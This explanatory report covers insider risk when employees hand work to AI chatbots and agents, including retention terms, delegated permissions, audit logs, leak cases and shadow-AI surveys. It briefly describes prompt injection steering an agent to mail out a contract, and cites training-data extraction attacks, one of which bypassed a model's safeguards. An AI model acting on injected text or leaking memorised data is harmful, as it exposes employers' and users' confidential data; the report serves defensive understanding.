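# Insider Risk When Employees Delegate Work to AI Assistants

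## What insider risk means and what delegating work to AI changes

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, data or premises will harm the organisation through that access. The harm can come from theft or sabotage, but companies report more incidents caused by carelessness, such as sending a file to the wrong address, losing a storage device or ignoring a security update. Organisations try to limit the risk with access rights, monitoring and training, mostly on the assumption that the employee who logs in also does the work.

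That assumption has weakened. Employees now hand drafting, coding, analysis and sometimes whole tasks to tools that run on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. These employees have the same access as before, and few mean any harm. But their work now passes through software that another company operates, under terms the employer may never have read.

### Who counts as an insider

The usual official definition in the United States comes from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes employees, contractors, vendors and a repair person with a badge. An insider threat is the potential for such a person to do harm with that access or knowledge, knowingly or not.

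A threat in this sense is only a possibility. *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines risk by also considering how likely the harmful act is and how much damage it would do. The guide comes from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, whose staff have studied insider cases since 2001. It includes likelihood and damage because no organisation has the money to prevent every incident, so each has to rank them. For example, pasting meeting notes into a chatbot is likely and mostly harmless, while pasting an unreleased product design is rarer but could do far more damage.

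Security departments usually sort insider incidents into three classes. The largest covers negligence and mistakes, which CISA treats separately. Negligent insiders generally know the rules and ignore them, while accidental ones make mistakes such as mistyping an email address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. The second class covers malicious insiders, who act for personal gain or out of a grievance. In the third, an outsider steals an employee's credentials and works under that employee's name. CISA does not list credential theft as a separate type, but industry studies do. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) attributes 53% of incidents to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to credential theft. DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, sponsored the study, and all 354 organisations in the sample had already suffered at least one such incident.

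Everyday use of AI at work belongs mostly to the first class, and it can involve either negligence or accident, as CISA distinguishes them. An analyst who puts customer data into a public chatbot knowing that the company forbids it is negligent, while a colleague who does so believing the chat is private has had an accident. Both are non-malicious insiders, and in both cases the data has left the company.

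Some security vendors would count the AI software itself as an insider. Rex Booth, chief information security officer at SailPoint, which sells identity-management software, argued for this in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026). CISA did not adopt this view when it revised its Insider Threat Mitigation Guide in September 2026; the new AI material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people. The vendors have a point, since an AI tool with a valid login can do the same damage as a person with one. But the tool has only the access somebody gave it, and the older usage, in which insiders are people, makes it easier to remember to ask who granted that access.

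### Tools, accounts and events

An AI assistant answers requests. It works on the text, code or files that a person supplies, and the person decides what to do with the result. An AI agent also takes actions. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe an agent in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) as a language model combined with external tools, data sources, memory and a planning process, with privileges to carry out its plans. Some agents can also create other agents to do parts of a task.

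The same AI product can go from only writing text to also taking actions. A chat application that could only write text last year may now send messages once its user connects a mailbox. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records such a shift for the personal plans of its AI model, Claude. In July 2026, the company added details on the data involved when Claude carries out longer tasks and works with third-party apps.

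A consumer account is a personal account under the provider's public terms, and the employee controls its settings. An enterprise account is governed by a contract between the provider and the employer. For example, OpenAI lets the employer decide who has access to ChatGPT's business products and which internal data sources to connect.

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools or accounts for work without the organisation's approval. It often involves a consumer account, but an employer can also approve a consumer account. SecureWorld noted that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security. The exception allowed the director to use the tool but did not change the terms under which OpenAI received the documents.

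Many employers use data loss prevention (DLP) software to detect such uploads. It checks data leaving a device or network, for instance in an email, an upload or a paste into a web page, against rules covering things such as card numbers and document labels. When data matches a rule, the software warns the employee, blocks the transfer or records it.

Each recorded match is a DLP event, which may be neither an incident nor a breach. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) defines an incident as a security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset. A breach is an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party; potential exposure is not enough. Verizon analysed more than 31,000 incidents, of which more than 22,000 were breaches, and separately charted 858,440 DLP events involving generative AI tools.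 Counting those events as breaches would give nearly forty times as many AI leaks as Verizon's confirmed breaches of every kind. How to classify a single paste into a chatbot can be arguable, because it depends on whether the AI provider counts as an unauthorised party, and two companies could reasonably disagree about that.

### One customer report, prepared three ways

Suppose an analyst at an equipment supplier has to prepare a quarterly report for a large customer. The report needs order figures, a list of complaints and a paragraph on the next contract.

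When the analyst does the work by hand, they log in to the sales database, export the customer's orders to a spreadsheet, look up the complaints in old emails, write the report and send it to the account manager. The data stays on systems that the employer runs or rents. Many companies kept their mail and files with cloud providers long before chatbots, but the employer chose those providers and signed the contracts. The work uses only the analyst's own permissions. The database and the mail server log what the account did, and the spreadsheet and the drafts remain in a company folder. The work still carries risk, because the analyst can send the report to the wrong customer.

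Now the analyst copies the order table and a dozen complaint emails into a chatbot and asks for a draft. The permissions have not changed, since the chatbot can't access any company systems and the analyst chooses all the data that goes in. But the AI provider now has a copy of that data, and what happens to it depends on which account the analyst used.

OpenAI stores content from consumer accounts on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. A limited number of its staff and contractors may look at that content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. OpenAI advises consumers not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review. Anthropic keeps consumer chats for five years if the user allows training on them, and for 30 days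 if the user does not.

Enterprise accounts change whether the provider trains on user data by default. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on data from individual accounts unless the user opts out, but it does not train on business customers' inputs or outputs unless the organisation opts in. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* gives the same default for commercial products, but if an employee sends feedback, for example through the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic may train on the chat.

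The record also depends on the account. With a consumer account, the transcript is in the analyst's personal history, which the employer has no right to access. ChatGPT's temporary mode saves no history, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the analyst deletes an ordinary chat, OpenAI erases it within 30 days, with some security and legal exceptions. The employer may have only a single DLP event, or only a finished report that shows no sign of the chatbot.

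Large enterprise customers can get much more. OpenAI's compliance interface gives them time-stamped conversations, uploaded files and the memories that ChatGPT has stored. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, the interface is available to Enterprise and Edu workspaces, so a small firm on the cheaper Business plan has its data excluded from training by default but can't get the same records. Anthropic lets organisation owners export Claude's audit logs for the past 180 days, but these list chats only by identifier, so administrators need a separate data export to read the text.

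**With an agent.** In the last version, the analyst connects an agent to the company mailbox and shared drive and types a single instruction to prepare the customer's quarterly report and send it to the account manager. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the general process. The agent takes the instruction, fetches material from connected systems, passes it to the language model, fetches more if the model calls for it, then acts and returns a response.

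The connection usually works through a standard called OAuth. The analyst approves the link once, and the mail service issues the agent a token, a string of characters that the agent sends with each later request. The agent then reads and sends mail with delegated permissions, which are access rights it uses on the analyst's behalf. The task needs perhaps twelve emails and three files, but the permission may cover every message and folder the analyst can open, including salary discussions and other customers' contracts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors give the example of a calendar bot that can see all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's data.

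Using an agent also changes what the provider receives. With the chatbot, the analyst saw each complaint before pasting it. The agent searches for relevant material and sends what it finds to the model, and a search for one customer's name can easily return a thread about another. The analyst may never learn which messages the agent opened.

The mail server logs a message from the analyst's account. The log may also show that software wrote and sent it, depending on how the company has set up the connection. The questions that Booth and colleagues list for NIST's project include how access systems can distinguish agents from people and how to link logged actions to the agent that took them. The US standards body therefore still considered both questions unresolved in February 2026.

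The agent's own transcript could fill the gap if the employer can get it, but at the end of March 2026 employers often could not. Anthropic told business customers that activity in Cowork, its agent for office tasks, did not appear in audit logs, the compliance interface or data exports, and that conversation history stayed on each user's computer. Owners could follow usage and tool activity through a separate data feed, but Anthropic said this did not replace audit logging and advised against using Cowork for regulated work.

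Anthropic has since closed much of that gap. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a new server-side record of each session that ties the prompts, responses and tool activity to a verified user. The feature is in beta and doesn't cover some ways of running the coding agent, such as sessions on other companies' cloud platforms. Anthropic states that the compliance interface is available only to Enterprise and developer-platform customers, which excludes the smaller Team plan.

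### Disclosure, borrowed rights and missing records

Between the first and last versions of the report, an outside company has received the customer's data, software has acted with the analyst's rights, and the employer may have lost the record of what happened. These changes do not always occur together. Using a chatbot on a consumer account discloses the data and leaves the employer without a transcript, but the chatbot does not act with anyone's permissions. An agent under a good enterprise contract uses many permissions, but it can leave a fuller record than an analyst working by hand who does not write down their reasoning. A measure against one of these problems may therefore do little about the others. For example, a contract that forbids training on company data does not reduce an agent's access to the mailbox. Similarly, the employer can use a complete log of the agent's session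 to find a misdirected email only after it has been sent.

Investigators also need the missing record to tell the classes of insider apart. Suppose the agent sends the customer's contract to an unknown address. The analyst may have worded the instruction badly, or may have wanted the contract to leak. An outsider may have stolen the analyst's password. An outsider may also have used a newer method, prompt injection, which means placing text in an email or document that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In all four cases the mail server may show the same entry, one message from the analyst's account with one attachment. To distinguish the cases, investigators need the wording of the request and a list of what the agent read before it sent the message. Both are in the session transcript, if anyone kept one.

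## How company data leaves through prompts, uploads and AI add-ons

Company data leaves most easily when an employee pastes it into a chat window, as the analyst did with the order table and the complaint emails. What the provider then does with its copy depends on the type of account, the user's settings and, since June 2026, sometimes which model the employee used.

### The path of a pasted document

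An employee's choice of account largely determines how much control the company has over the data they share. OpenAI lets a person stay signed in to work and personal accounts at once and switch between them. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* explains that the two accounts do not share chats, files or settings, and that the employer's controls cover only the work account. The owner of an Enterprise workspace can block switching. Otherwise, a hurried analyst can easily put the order table in their personal account.

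The app may also send more than the analyst pasted. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which covers personal use of the Gemini assistant, lists web addresses and page content from Chrome among the data Google collects. On phones, the list includes contacts, call logs and screen content.

An encrypted connection stops others from reading the text on its way to the provider's servers, but the provider has to decrypt it before a model can work on it. The provider may then share consumer content with other companies. OpenAI sends selected portions to service providers for safety work and for data annotation, in which people label text. A work account gives the employer a legal say in how the provider handles its data. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, the employer is the "controller" of the data and Anthropic is a "processor", which may use it only as the employer instructs.

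**Retention.** A company contract does not always shorten the time the provider keeps a chat. OpenAI saves business chats indefinitely by default, according to its *Data governance and compliance*, although Enterprise owners can set a limit. Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans* describes the same option for Claude. The table below also draws on OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and two Anthropic pages, *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses.

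| Provider | Account | If the user does nothing | After the user deletes the chat | Longer in some cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Personal | No time limit | Gone within 30 days | Security or legal reasons |
| OpenAI | Business, Enterprise | No time limit, unless an Enterprise owner sets one | Gone within 30 days | Security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic | Personal | Stays in the chat history | Gone within 30 days | Up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if safety systems flag the chat |
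| Anthropic | Team, Enterprise | Stays in the chat history, unless an Enterprise owner sets a limit | Gone within 30 days | Up to 2 years if safety systems flag the chat |
| Google | Personal | 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Deleted, except chats that reviewers have read | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats |

Some ordinary employees could plausibly trigger a flag by doing their jobs, such as a security engineer who asks for help with attack code.

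Banks, hospitals and law firms often want AI providers to keep none of their data. They can sign up for zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor answers after it has replied. In June 2026 Anthropic ended that option for Claude Fable 5 and its other most capable models and set a 30-day minimum retention period, even for customers who reach the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work.

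Business customers objected to the retention requirement. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reported that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of the models. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI began testing an alternative in August that sends it only a narrow safety signal, while the prompts stay on the customer's infrastructure or under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic announced a similar system in September. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default, with zero retention as a temporary option for eligible firms. Other firms have to choose between zero retention and the newest Claude models, so Willing goes too far in describing the requirement as dropped.

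**Staff review.** Google says that human reviewers, some from outside firms, read a subset of personal Gemini chats to improve its models. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to those firms. A user can stop this by turning off a setting called Keep activity, but reviewers may still read chats for safety reasons. The scale of contractors' access to consumer chats at OpenAI is in dispute. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that other companies' staff review millions of conversations without consent.

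An employer's administrators may also be able to read and delete the chats in a work account. OpenAI wrote this into its enterprise privacy terms in May 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. If an employee opened an account with a company email address and the employer later claims that email domain, OpenAI may give the employer's administrator access to the account's data.

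**Training and memory.** Opting out of training does not undo past training. OpenAI leaves new conversations out of training after a user opts out. Anthropic also stops using earlier chats, but cannot remove them from models it has already trained. If a Gemini user sends feedback, even with Keep activity off, Google collects up to 24 hours of the preceding chats, including uploaded files, and may use them to improve its services. An analyst who reports a bad summary of a contract may therefore give Google the contract for a purpose they had declined.

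Assistants can also keep facts from one conversation and use them in later ones. ChatGPT's temporary chats create no memories, but they can use existing ones if the user leaves personalisation on. An analyst who wants to remove a customer's details should check the memory settings as well as the chat history. An analyst who changes jobs also keeps any memories stored in a personal account.

A share link lets other people open a private chat. On OpenAI's Business plan, teammates can use these links to show each other chosen conversations. Canvas, a Gemini feature for building small apps, can expose data more widely. Google warns that anyone with an app's public link can view and edit the data saved in the app, and that the app's creator can copy that data elsewhere.

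Deleting a chat may not delete every copy of the data shared in it. A file saved to ChatGPT's Library stays there until the user deletes it separately, and OpenAI keeps a file uploaded as knowledge for a custom chatbot until someone deletes the chatbot. Disconnecting a mailbox or a shared drive stops future access, but OpenAI keeps the conversations that already used data from it.

### Notetakers, browser extensions and built-in features

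A meeting notetaker records a call, transcribes it and uses a language model to summarize it. The audio goes to the notetaker's maker, and the text often goes on to a separate model provider. The employee who switches the tool on therefore decides to share what everyone in the meeting says, including any customer's staff. The transcript also includes remarks that a colleague taking notes would usually leave out, such as an aside about redundancies. If the employee signed up privately, the recording falls under consumer terms and the employer may have no copy.

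A browser extension can take data without the employee pasting anything. If it has permission to read web pages, it can read whatever the employee opens, including pages behind the company login, such as the sales database. An employee who clicks "summarise" may send the whole page to the extension's developer, who passes it to a model provider. Unless the employer bought the extension itself, it has no contract with either of them.

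AI features in software the firm already uses are harder to notice, because the employer approved the software years ago. Slack, the workplace messaging service, publishes details of add-ons in its app directory. According to the entry for one that runs on OpenAI's models, other companies (sub-processors) also handle the data, and training on customer data is off by default.

Add-on makers usually reach the model through the provider's developer interface (API), which has different terms from the chat products. OpenAI may keep API prompts and answers in logs that it uses to detect abuse. Anthropic normally deletes API data within 30 days. An employer that wants stricter terms has to get them from the add-on's maker, which may not have negotiated them with the model provider. Anthropic, for instance, lets certain products built on Claude offer zero retention to their business customers.

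When a Gemini user works with a connected third-party service, that service handles the data under its own privacy policy. Google does not monitor or secure data from custom apps that users connect themselves.

Once a document has left by any of these routes, four harms can follow. The provider's staff or contractors may see it. An outsider may get into the account or find a public link. A court may order the provider to hand over its logs. A later model may reproduce part of the text for a stranger. The evidence for each is very different, though people often treat them as a single leak.

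### Disclosure to the provider: Samsung and CISA

Every paste into an AI assistant discloses data to the provider, and Samsung's 2023 leaks are the best-known example. Samsung had allowed engineers to use ChatGPT to help fix source code, according to KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*. In April its semiconductor division found three cases in which engineers had uploaded sensitive material. Fortune (2023), citing Korean media, described one employee who pasted in confidential source code to repair a faulty database and another who shared an entire meeting to get minutes written. None of them seems to have meant harm.

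At the end of April, Samsung banned generative AI services and warned that violations could lead to dismissal. It later called the ban temporary and was already developing its own tool. According to Carrier Management (2023), Samsung wrote in its memo that outside companies would store the data on their servers, that Samsung would find it hard to retrieve or delete, and that other users might see it. In an internal survey, 65% of respondents considered such services a security risk.

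The concerns in the memo about storage and deletion were well founded. Such disclosure can also weaken a company's claim that its code is a trade secret. But Asia News Network's *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* noted that it was unclear whether any of the material had reached other users. Samsung also had fewer alternatives than a company has now. OpenAI had stopped training on API data by default only that March and did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise until August.

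The same harm can occur with permission, as it did when CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded contracting documents to ChatGPT. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) retells the account that four Department of Homeland Security officials gave to Politico. Gottumukkala asked to use ChatGPT soon after he became acting director in May 2025, when the department blocked it for most employees. The documents were not classified but were marked "for official use only". In August the agency's sensors raised several alerts in one week, and senior officials began a review of possible damage.

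CISA replied that Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". It disputed the dates, saying that he last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025 under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. That seems inconsistent with alerts in August, unless the sensors reported the uploads late. CISA did not describe the controls, but they evidently did not stop the uploads, and an alert sent afterward cannot recover the file.

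The outcome of the review was still unclear when the story broke in January 2026. Grassley (2026), the Republican senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala the following week. He asked for the findings of the review, the limits of the permission and a list of the uploaded documents. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files.

TechRepublic also reported that ChatGPT had more than 800 million active users and that officials worried about how quickly sensitive material could spread. But those users could see an uploaded file's contents only if someone shared the chat, or if OpenAI trained a model on the file and the model reproduced it.

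### Leaked accounts and public links

A stolen password gives an attacker the victim's whole chat history, including every document still in it, and long retention makes that history more valuable. The employer can suspend a work account once it learns of the theft, but it can't suspend an employee's personal account and may never learn that anyone broke into it. Willing reported that Anthropic, in defending its 30-day rule, said some attempts to misuse its models involved stolen credentials of enterprise customers. Anthropic was describing attackers who wanted to use the model, though, and gave no count of stolen chat histories.

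Public links have exposed AI chats before. In July 2025 the magazine Fast Company reported that Google's search results included thousands of ChatGPT conversations whose users had created share links and ticked a box that made the chats discoverable. OpenAI soon removed the option. Faults at the provider can also expose chats. In March 2023, shortly before the Samsung uploads came to light, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats.

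### Courts and chat logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in late 2023. In 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. The court excluded ChatGPT Enterprise. A small firm on the Team plan, now called Business, therefore lost the 30-day deletion that OpenAI had promised, even though it was paying for a company account.

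OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI said it still held some data from April to September 2025, under restricted access, because the Times continued to demand it. An employee who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore could not assume it was gone.

The publishers have also obtained logs. They first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal and other private information removed, then tried to hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported in January 2026 that District Judge Sidney Stein had upheld the order to produce all 20 million. Stein found that the sample size, the removal of identifying details and a protective order gave users enough privacy. The chats date from December 2022 to November 2024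 and include none from Business, Enterprise, Edu or API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). But they could include employees' work on personal accounts, and a pasted contract might still be identifiable after the user's name is removed.

Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to produce a further 88 million output logs. In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, according to Stanciuc's *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case* (2026). The publishers are looking for traces of their own articles, and a protective order limits what they can do with the logs. Most employers probably face a greater risk from a lawsuit of their own, in which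 an opponent asks for their employees' chats.

### Reproduction by a later model

Language models sometimes store passages from their training data well enough to repeat them word for word. Researchers call this memorisation and have demonstrated it many times. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reports recovering hundreds of passages from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some had appeared in only one training document. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. ChatGPT eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. The researchers collected more than 10,000 such passages for about $200.

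Later models still memorise training data. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models. They recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. They recovered about 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to bypass safeguards, and 4% from GPT-4.1.

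These results are limited evidence about pasted documents, because the experiments recovered books and web text and did not test whether a document from one user's chat could come back out to another user. For a single paste the risk is probably small. Models memorise text more readily the more often it appears in their training data, and copies of Harry Potter are all over the web, while an internal price list might appear only once. The price list would also have to come from an account with training switched on, get through the provider's selection and filtering, and match another user's question. The risk is larger for text that many employees paste repeatedly, such as a standard contract or a shared code file.

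Companies can do little about this risk afterwards. Provider filters are unlikely to help, because the provider has to know which text to block. OpenAI, which built a filter to block the repetition of protected books and news articles, has no list of other companies' internal documents. Deleting the chat does not help if training has begun, since Anthropic states that the data stays in training runs already in progress and in finished models. The company also cannot readily find out whether its data was used, because providers do not let outsiders search their training data.

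## Why employees use unapproved AI tools and hide it

When company data leaves through a personal ChatGPT account, a private notetaker or a browser extension, an employee rather than the employer has usually chosen the tool. The reasons tend to follow a fairly predictable order, from finding a tool to deciding not to mention it.

### From a quick draft to a hidden one

Employees already have useful AI tools within reach. An analyst with a quarterly report to write needs no budget or installation to open a chatbot, and has probably used one at home. PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports that, among staff at large companies who had used AI for work, 89% had brought a tool to the office after using it privately. A leader at an Australian infrastructure operator, interviewed for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and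 colleagues, 2026), remarked that "Everybody has Gemini on their phone". The analyst saves time that same afternoon, while any harm falls on the employer later and may go unnoticed.

Employees may use unapproved AI tools because their company offers no approved one. BlackFog (2026), which sells software against data theft, reported that 63% of 2,000 British and American employees thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. An approved tool may also arrive late or do less than public tools. Leaders of the Australian operators blamed delays on five-year planning cycles and the price of licences. By the time their companies offered a tool, staff were used to the public ones, and some kept using them. In PagerDuty's survey, 44% had used AI to get around the limits of company-approved tools. According to IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the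 US workforce creating shadow AI risks?*, 80% of American office workers use AI in their jobs, but only 22% rely solely on tools their employer provides.

Executives and staff also describe their organisations' AI rules very differently. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), 65% of executives call their organisation's AI policies "very clear", while 57% of knowledge workers find them unclear, hard to find or non-existent. Fortune (2026) reported that 34% of workers did not know which tools their employer had approved and that only 21% had ever received a warning about AI policy, although 78% of executives wanted to discipline employees for unapproved use. Employees also read their bosses' enthusiasm for AI as permission. Even approved tools can leave them in doubt. One Australian interviewee described staff using approved software on data they were allowed to open, but in ways that nobody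 had assessed. Whether a rule violation was negligent or accidental therefore depends on what the employee knew, which a DLP event does not record.

PagerDuty asked people who use AI for work why they might hide it. Avoiding scrutiny from managers was among the top reasons, at 33%, and 29% were unsure whether the company allowed their use. Another 29% said they would not hide it. The fear of scrutiny has some basis, since 48% of those who had used tools they believed the company barred reported formal consequences such as a warning. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 21% in Fortune's figures, even allowing for the different groups of people, and one of the two probably doesn't reflect ordinary offices well.

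Concealment also keeps the earlier causes in place. If employees use personal accounts because the approved assistant can't read spreadsheets, but nobody admits it, the IT department has no reason to buy a better assistant.

Security departments knew much of this pattern before chatbots existed. They call it shadow IT, meaning any technology that staff use for work without approval, such as a personal file-sharing account. Much of the research that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues review treats shadow AI as an extension of shadow IT, and one of their interviewees called it "just a new variant of the same problem". Several studies, however, describe a difference in what IT staff can remove. An unapproved program usually sits on a laptop or a server, where they can find and delete it, whereas a prompt leaves nothing to delete and the data has left the organization as soon as the employee presses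 Enter. An inventory of installed software, a standard remedy for shadow IT, therefore catches less shadow AI.

### The Melbourne and KPMG survey

The largest survey on the subject is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which covered 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. A University of Melbourne team ran the research independently, with funding from the university and the consulting firm KPMG. The team recruited between 1,001 and 1,098 people in each country through research panels and matched them to national statistics on age, gender and region. Professional translators translated the questions into each language and then back into English to check them.

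About 32,000 of the respondents had jobs. The researchers asked those who used AI at work how often they had done certain things, from never to very often. The answers include these:

- 44% had used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines (13% rarely, 31% sometimes or more often).
- 48% had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public AI tool.
- 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether the employer allowed it.
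- 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI (19% rarely, 42% sometimes or more often).

The 44% and 61% figures are widely quoted and easy to misread. Both count people who engaged in the behaviour only once or twice, and both exclude the 27% of employees who never use AI at work, so the 44% is roughly a third of all employees. A person who hides their AI use may also be using a tool the company bought. The 61% therefore measures reluctance to admit any AI use, which overlaps with shadow AI but is much broader. Some of that reluctance must be about credit, since 55% had presented AI-generated content as their own. But 48% worried about being left behind if they did not use AI, and many employees therefore feel pressure both to use it and to hide it.

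The researchers think that the true rates may be higher, because people under-report bad behaviour even in an anonymous survey.

Only 41% of employees said that their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, while 6% reported a ban, 34% reported no policy and 19% did not know. Breaches and uploads were most common among employees who reported a ban, at 67%, compared with 33% among those who reported no policy. This is weak evidence about the effect of bans, because employees cannot breach a policy that does not exist.

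Careless or improper use was also more common among the young, the well paid and, more surprisingly, people with AI training (63%, against 46% of those without). These gaps remained after the researchers controlled for how often people used AI, but each trait accounted for only about 3 or 4% of the variation. The researchers suggest that such people may have formed their habits before any rules existed, or may feel that their knowledge or seniority entitles them to decide for themselves.

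### Newer surveys, and senior staff

The Melbourne answers are almost two years old, and rates in later surveys have mostly been higher. In April 2026, Wakefield Research surveyed 1,250 office workers in Australia, Japan, Britain and the United States for PagerDuty. Of those who had used AI for work, 66% had used tools they believed company policy did not allow. BlackFog's November 2025 survey put the use of unsanctioned tools at 49%, and Okta put use without approval at 52%.

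The 44% and 66% figures are not evidence of a rise, because the surveys sampled different groups. PagerDuty left out IT staff and companies with revenue below $500 million, while the Melbourne sample ranged from manual workers to managers and included very small firms. Company size itself seems to matter, since PagerDuty's figure was 72% at companies with 1,500 or more employees and 60% at smaller ones. All three companies also sell software to the IT and security departments that worry about such numbers.

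Senior staff appear to be at least as relaxed about the rules as other employees. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and C-level executives believed that speed trumps privacy or security, compared with 37% of people in administrative roles. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) attributes the same figures to Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. But Teramind surveyed 300 security leaders, who can't answer for frontline staff, so the figures probably come from BlackFog's survey and should be counted only once.

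PagerDuty similarly found that 46% of senior leaders would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk a refusal, compared with 39% of all respondents. Among all respondents, 81% thought that leaders got different rules or treatment, and 78% of the senior leaders agreed. The leaders' seniority may matter more than the raw percentages, because an executive's mailbox holds salary plans and unannounced deals, and because staff notice when leaders break rules without consequences. Still, these results mostly measure attitudes, and a director who puts speed first may never paste anything confidential into an AI tool.

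### Interviews at 27 infrastructure operators

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people at 27 organisations between December 2025 and April 2026, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. Ten of the organisations were in energy, ten in water and sewerage and seven in communications. The participants, most of them executives or senior managers, were recruited through industry and government networks. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Three researchers coded the first six transcripts together to agree on themes, then coded the rest separately and compared their readings. They did not calculate how often the coders agreed, which is normal for this kind of interpretive work but means readers have to rely on the researchers' judgement.

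At 26 of the 27 organisations, interviewees described shadow AI as common. One estimated that 80 or 90% of people used it, and another said that anyone who denied it was "probably dreaming". The remaining organisation had blocked unapproved tools early on, but blocks on company systems would not show what staff did on their own phones. Users included managers, developers and administrators with high-level permissions. They mostly used the tools to draft documents, look up regulations and get help with code. Nobody reported unapproved agents. Most use involved typing into chat windows, though a few interviewees knew of staff who had experimented with building their own document-search tools.

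The researchers use these accounts to identify three ways shadow AI weakens security. They use the term "assurance boundary" for the systems, logs and procedures within which a company can observe what happens to its data and later prove it.

- **Boundary bypass.** An employee gives data to a public AI service, so it leaves through a channel that the employer's controls do not cover. The employer may know that staff use ChatGPT and still have no idea what for.
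- **Unassessed capability expansion.** A software supplier turns on an AI feature in a product the company approved long ago, or employees put an approved tool to a new use. One interviewee described an AI analysis that revealed what colleagues earned without breaking any access rule. Permissions control which files a person can open, and the AI had combined information from sources that were each open to that person.
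- **Loss of observability.** Technically skilled staff install models or build their own document-search tools outside the approval process. These tools can reach internal data and keep no audit trail, so the company can't later reconstruct who used what.

An employee who uses an AI feature added to software the company told them to use is less clearly breaking the rules than one who visits a forbidden website.

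The researchers call the combined effect "assurance erosion". An operator can look compliant on paper but be unable to prove it when a regulator asks how a document was produced. This matters a lot for infrastructure operators, which Australian law requires to manage risks and report cyber incidents, and probably less for an ordinary retailer.

Interviewees reported no major incidents, but they did report smaller ones. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and draft regulatory submissions to public tools. At one organisation, they had also uploaded code files containing personal information, which counted as a privacy breach. Another organisation's DLP software had recorded more than 1,300 events in a month. Interviewees attributed these cases to ignorance or good intentions.

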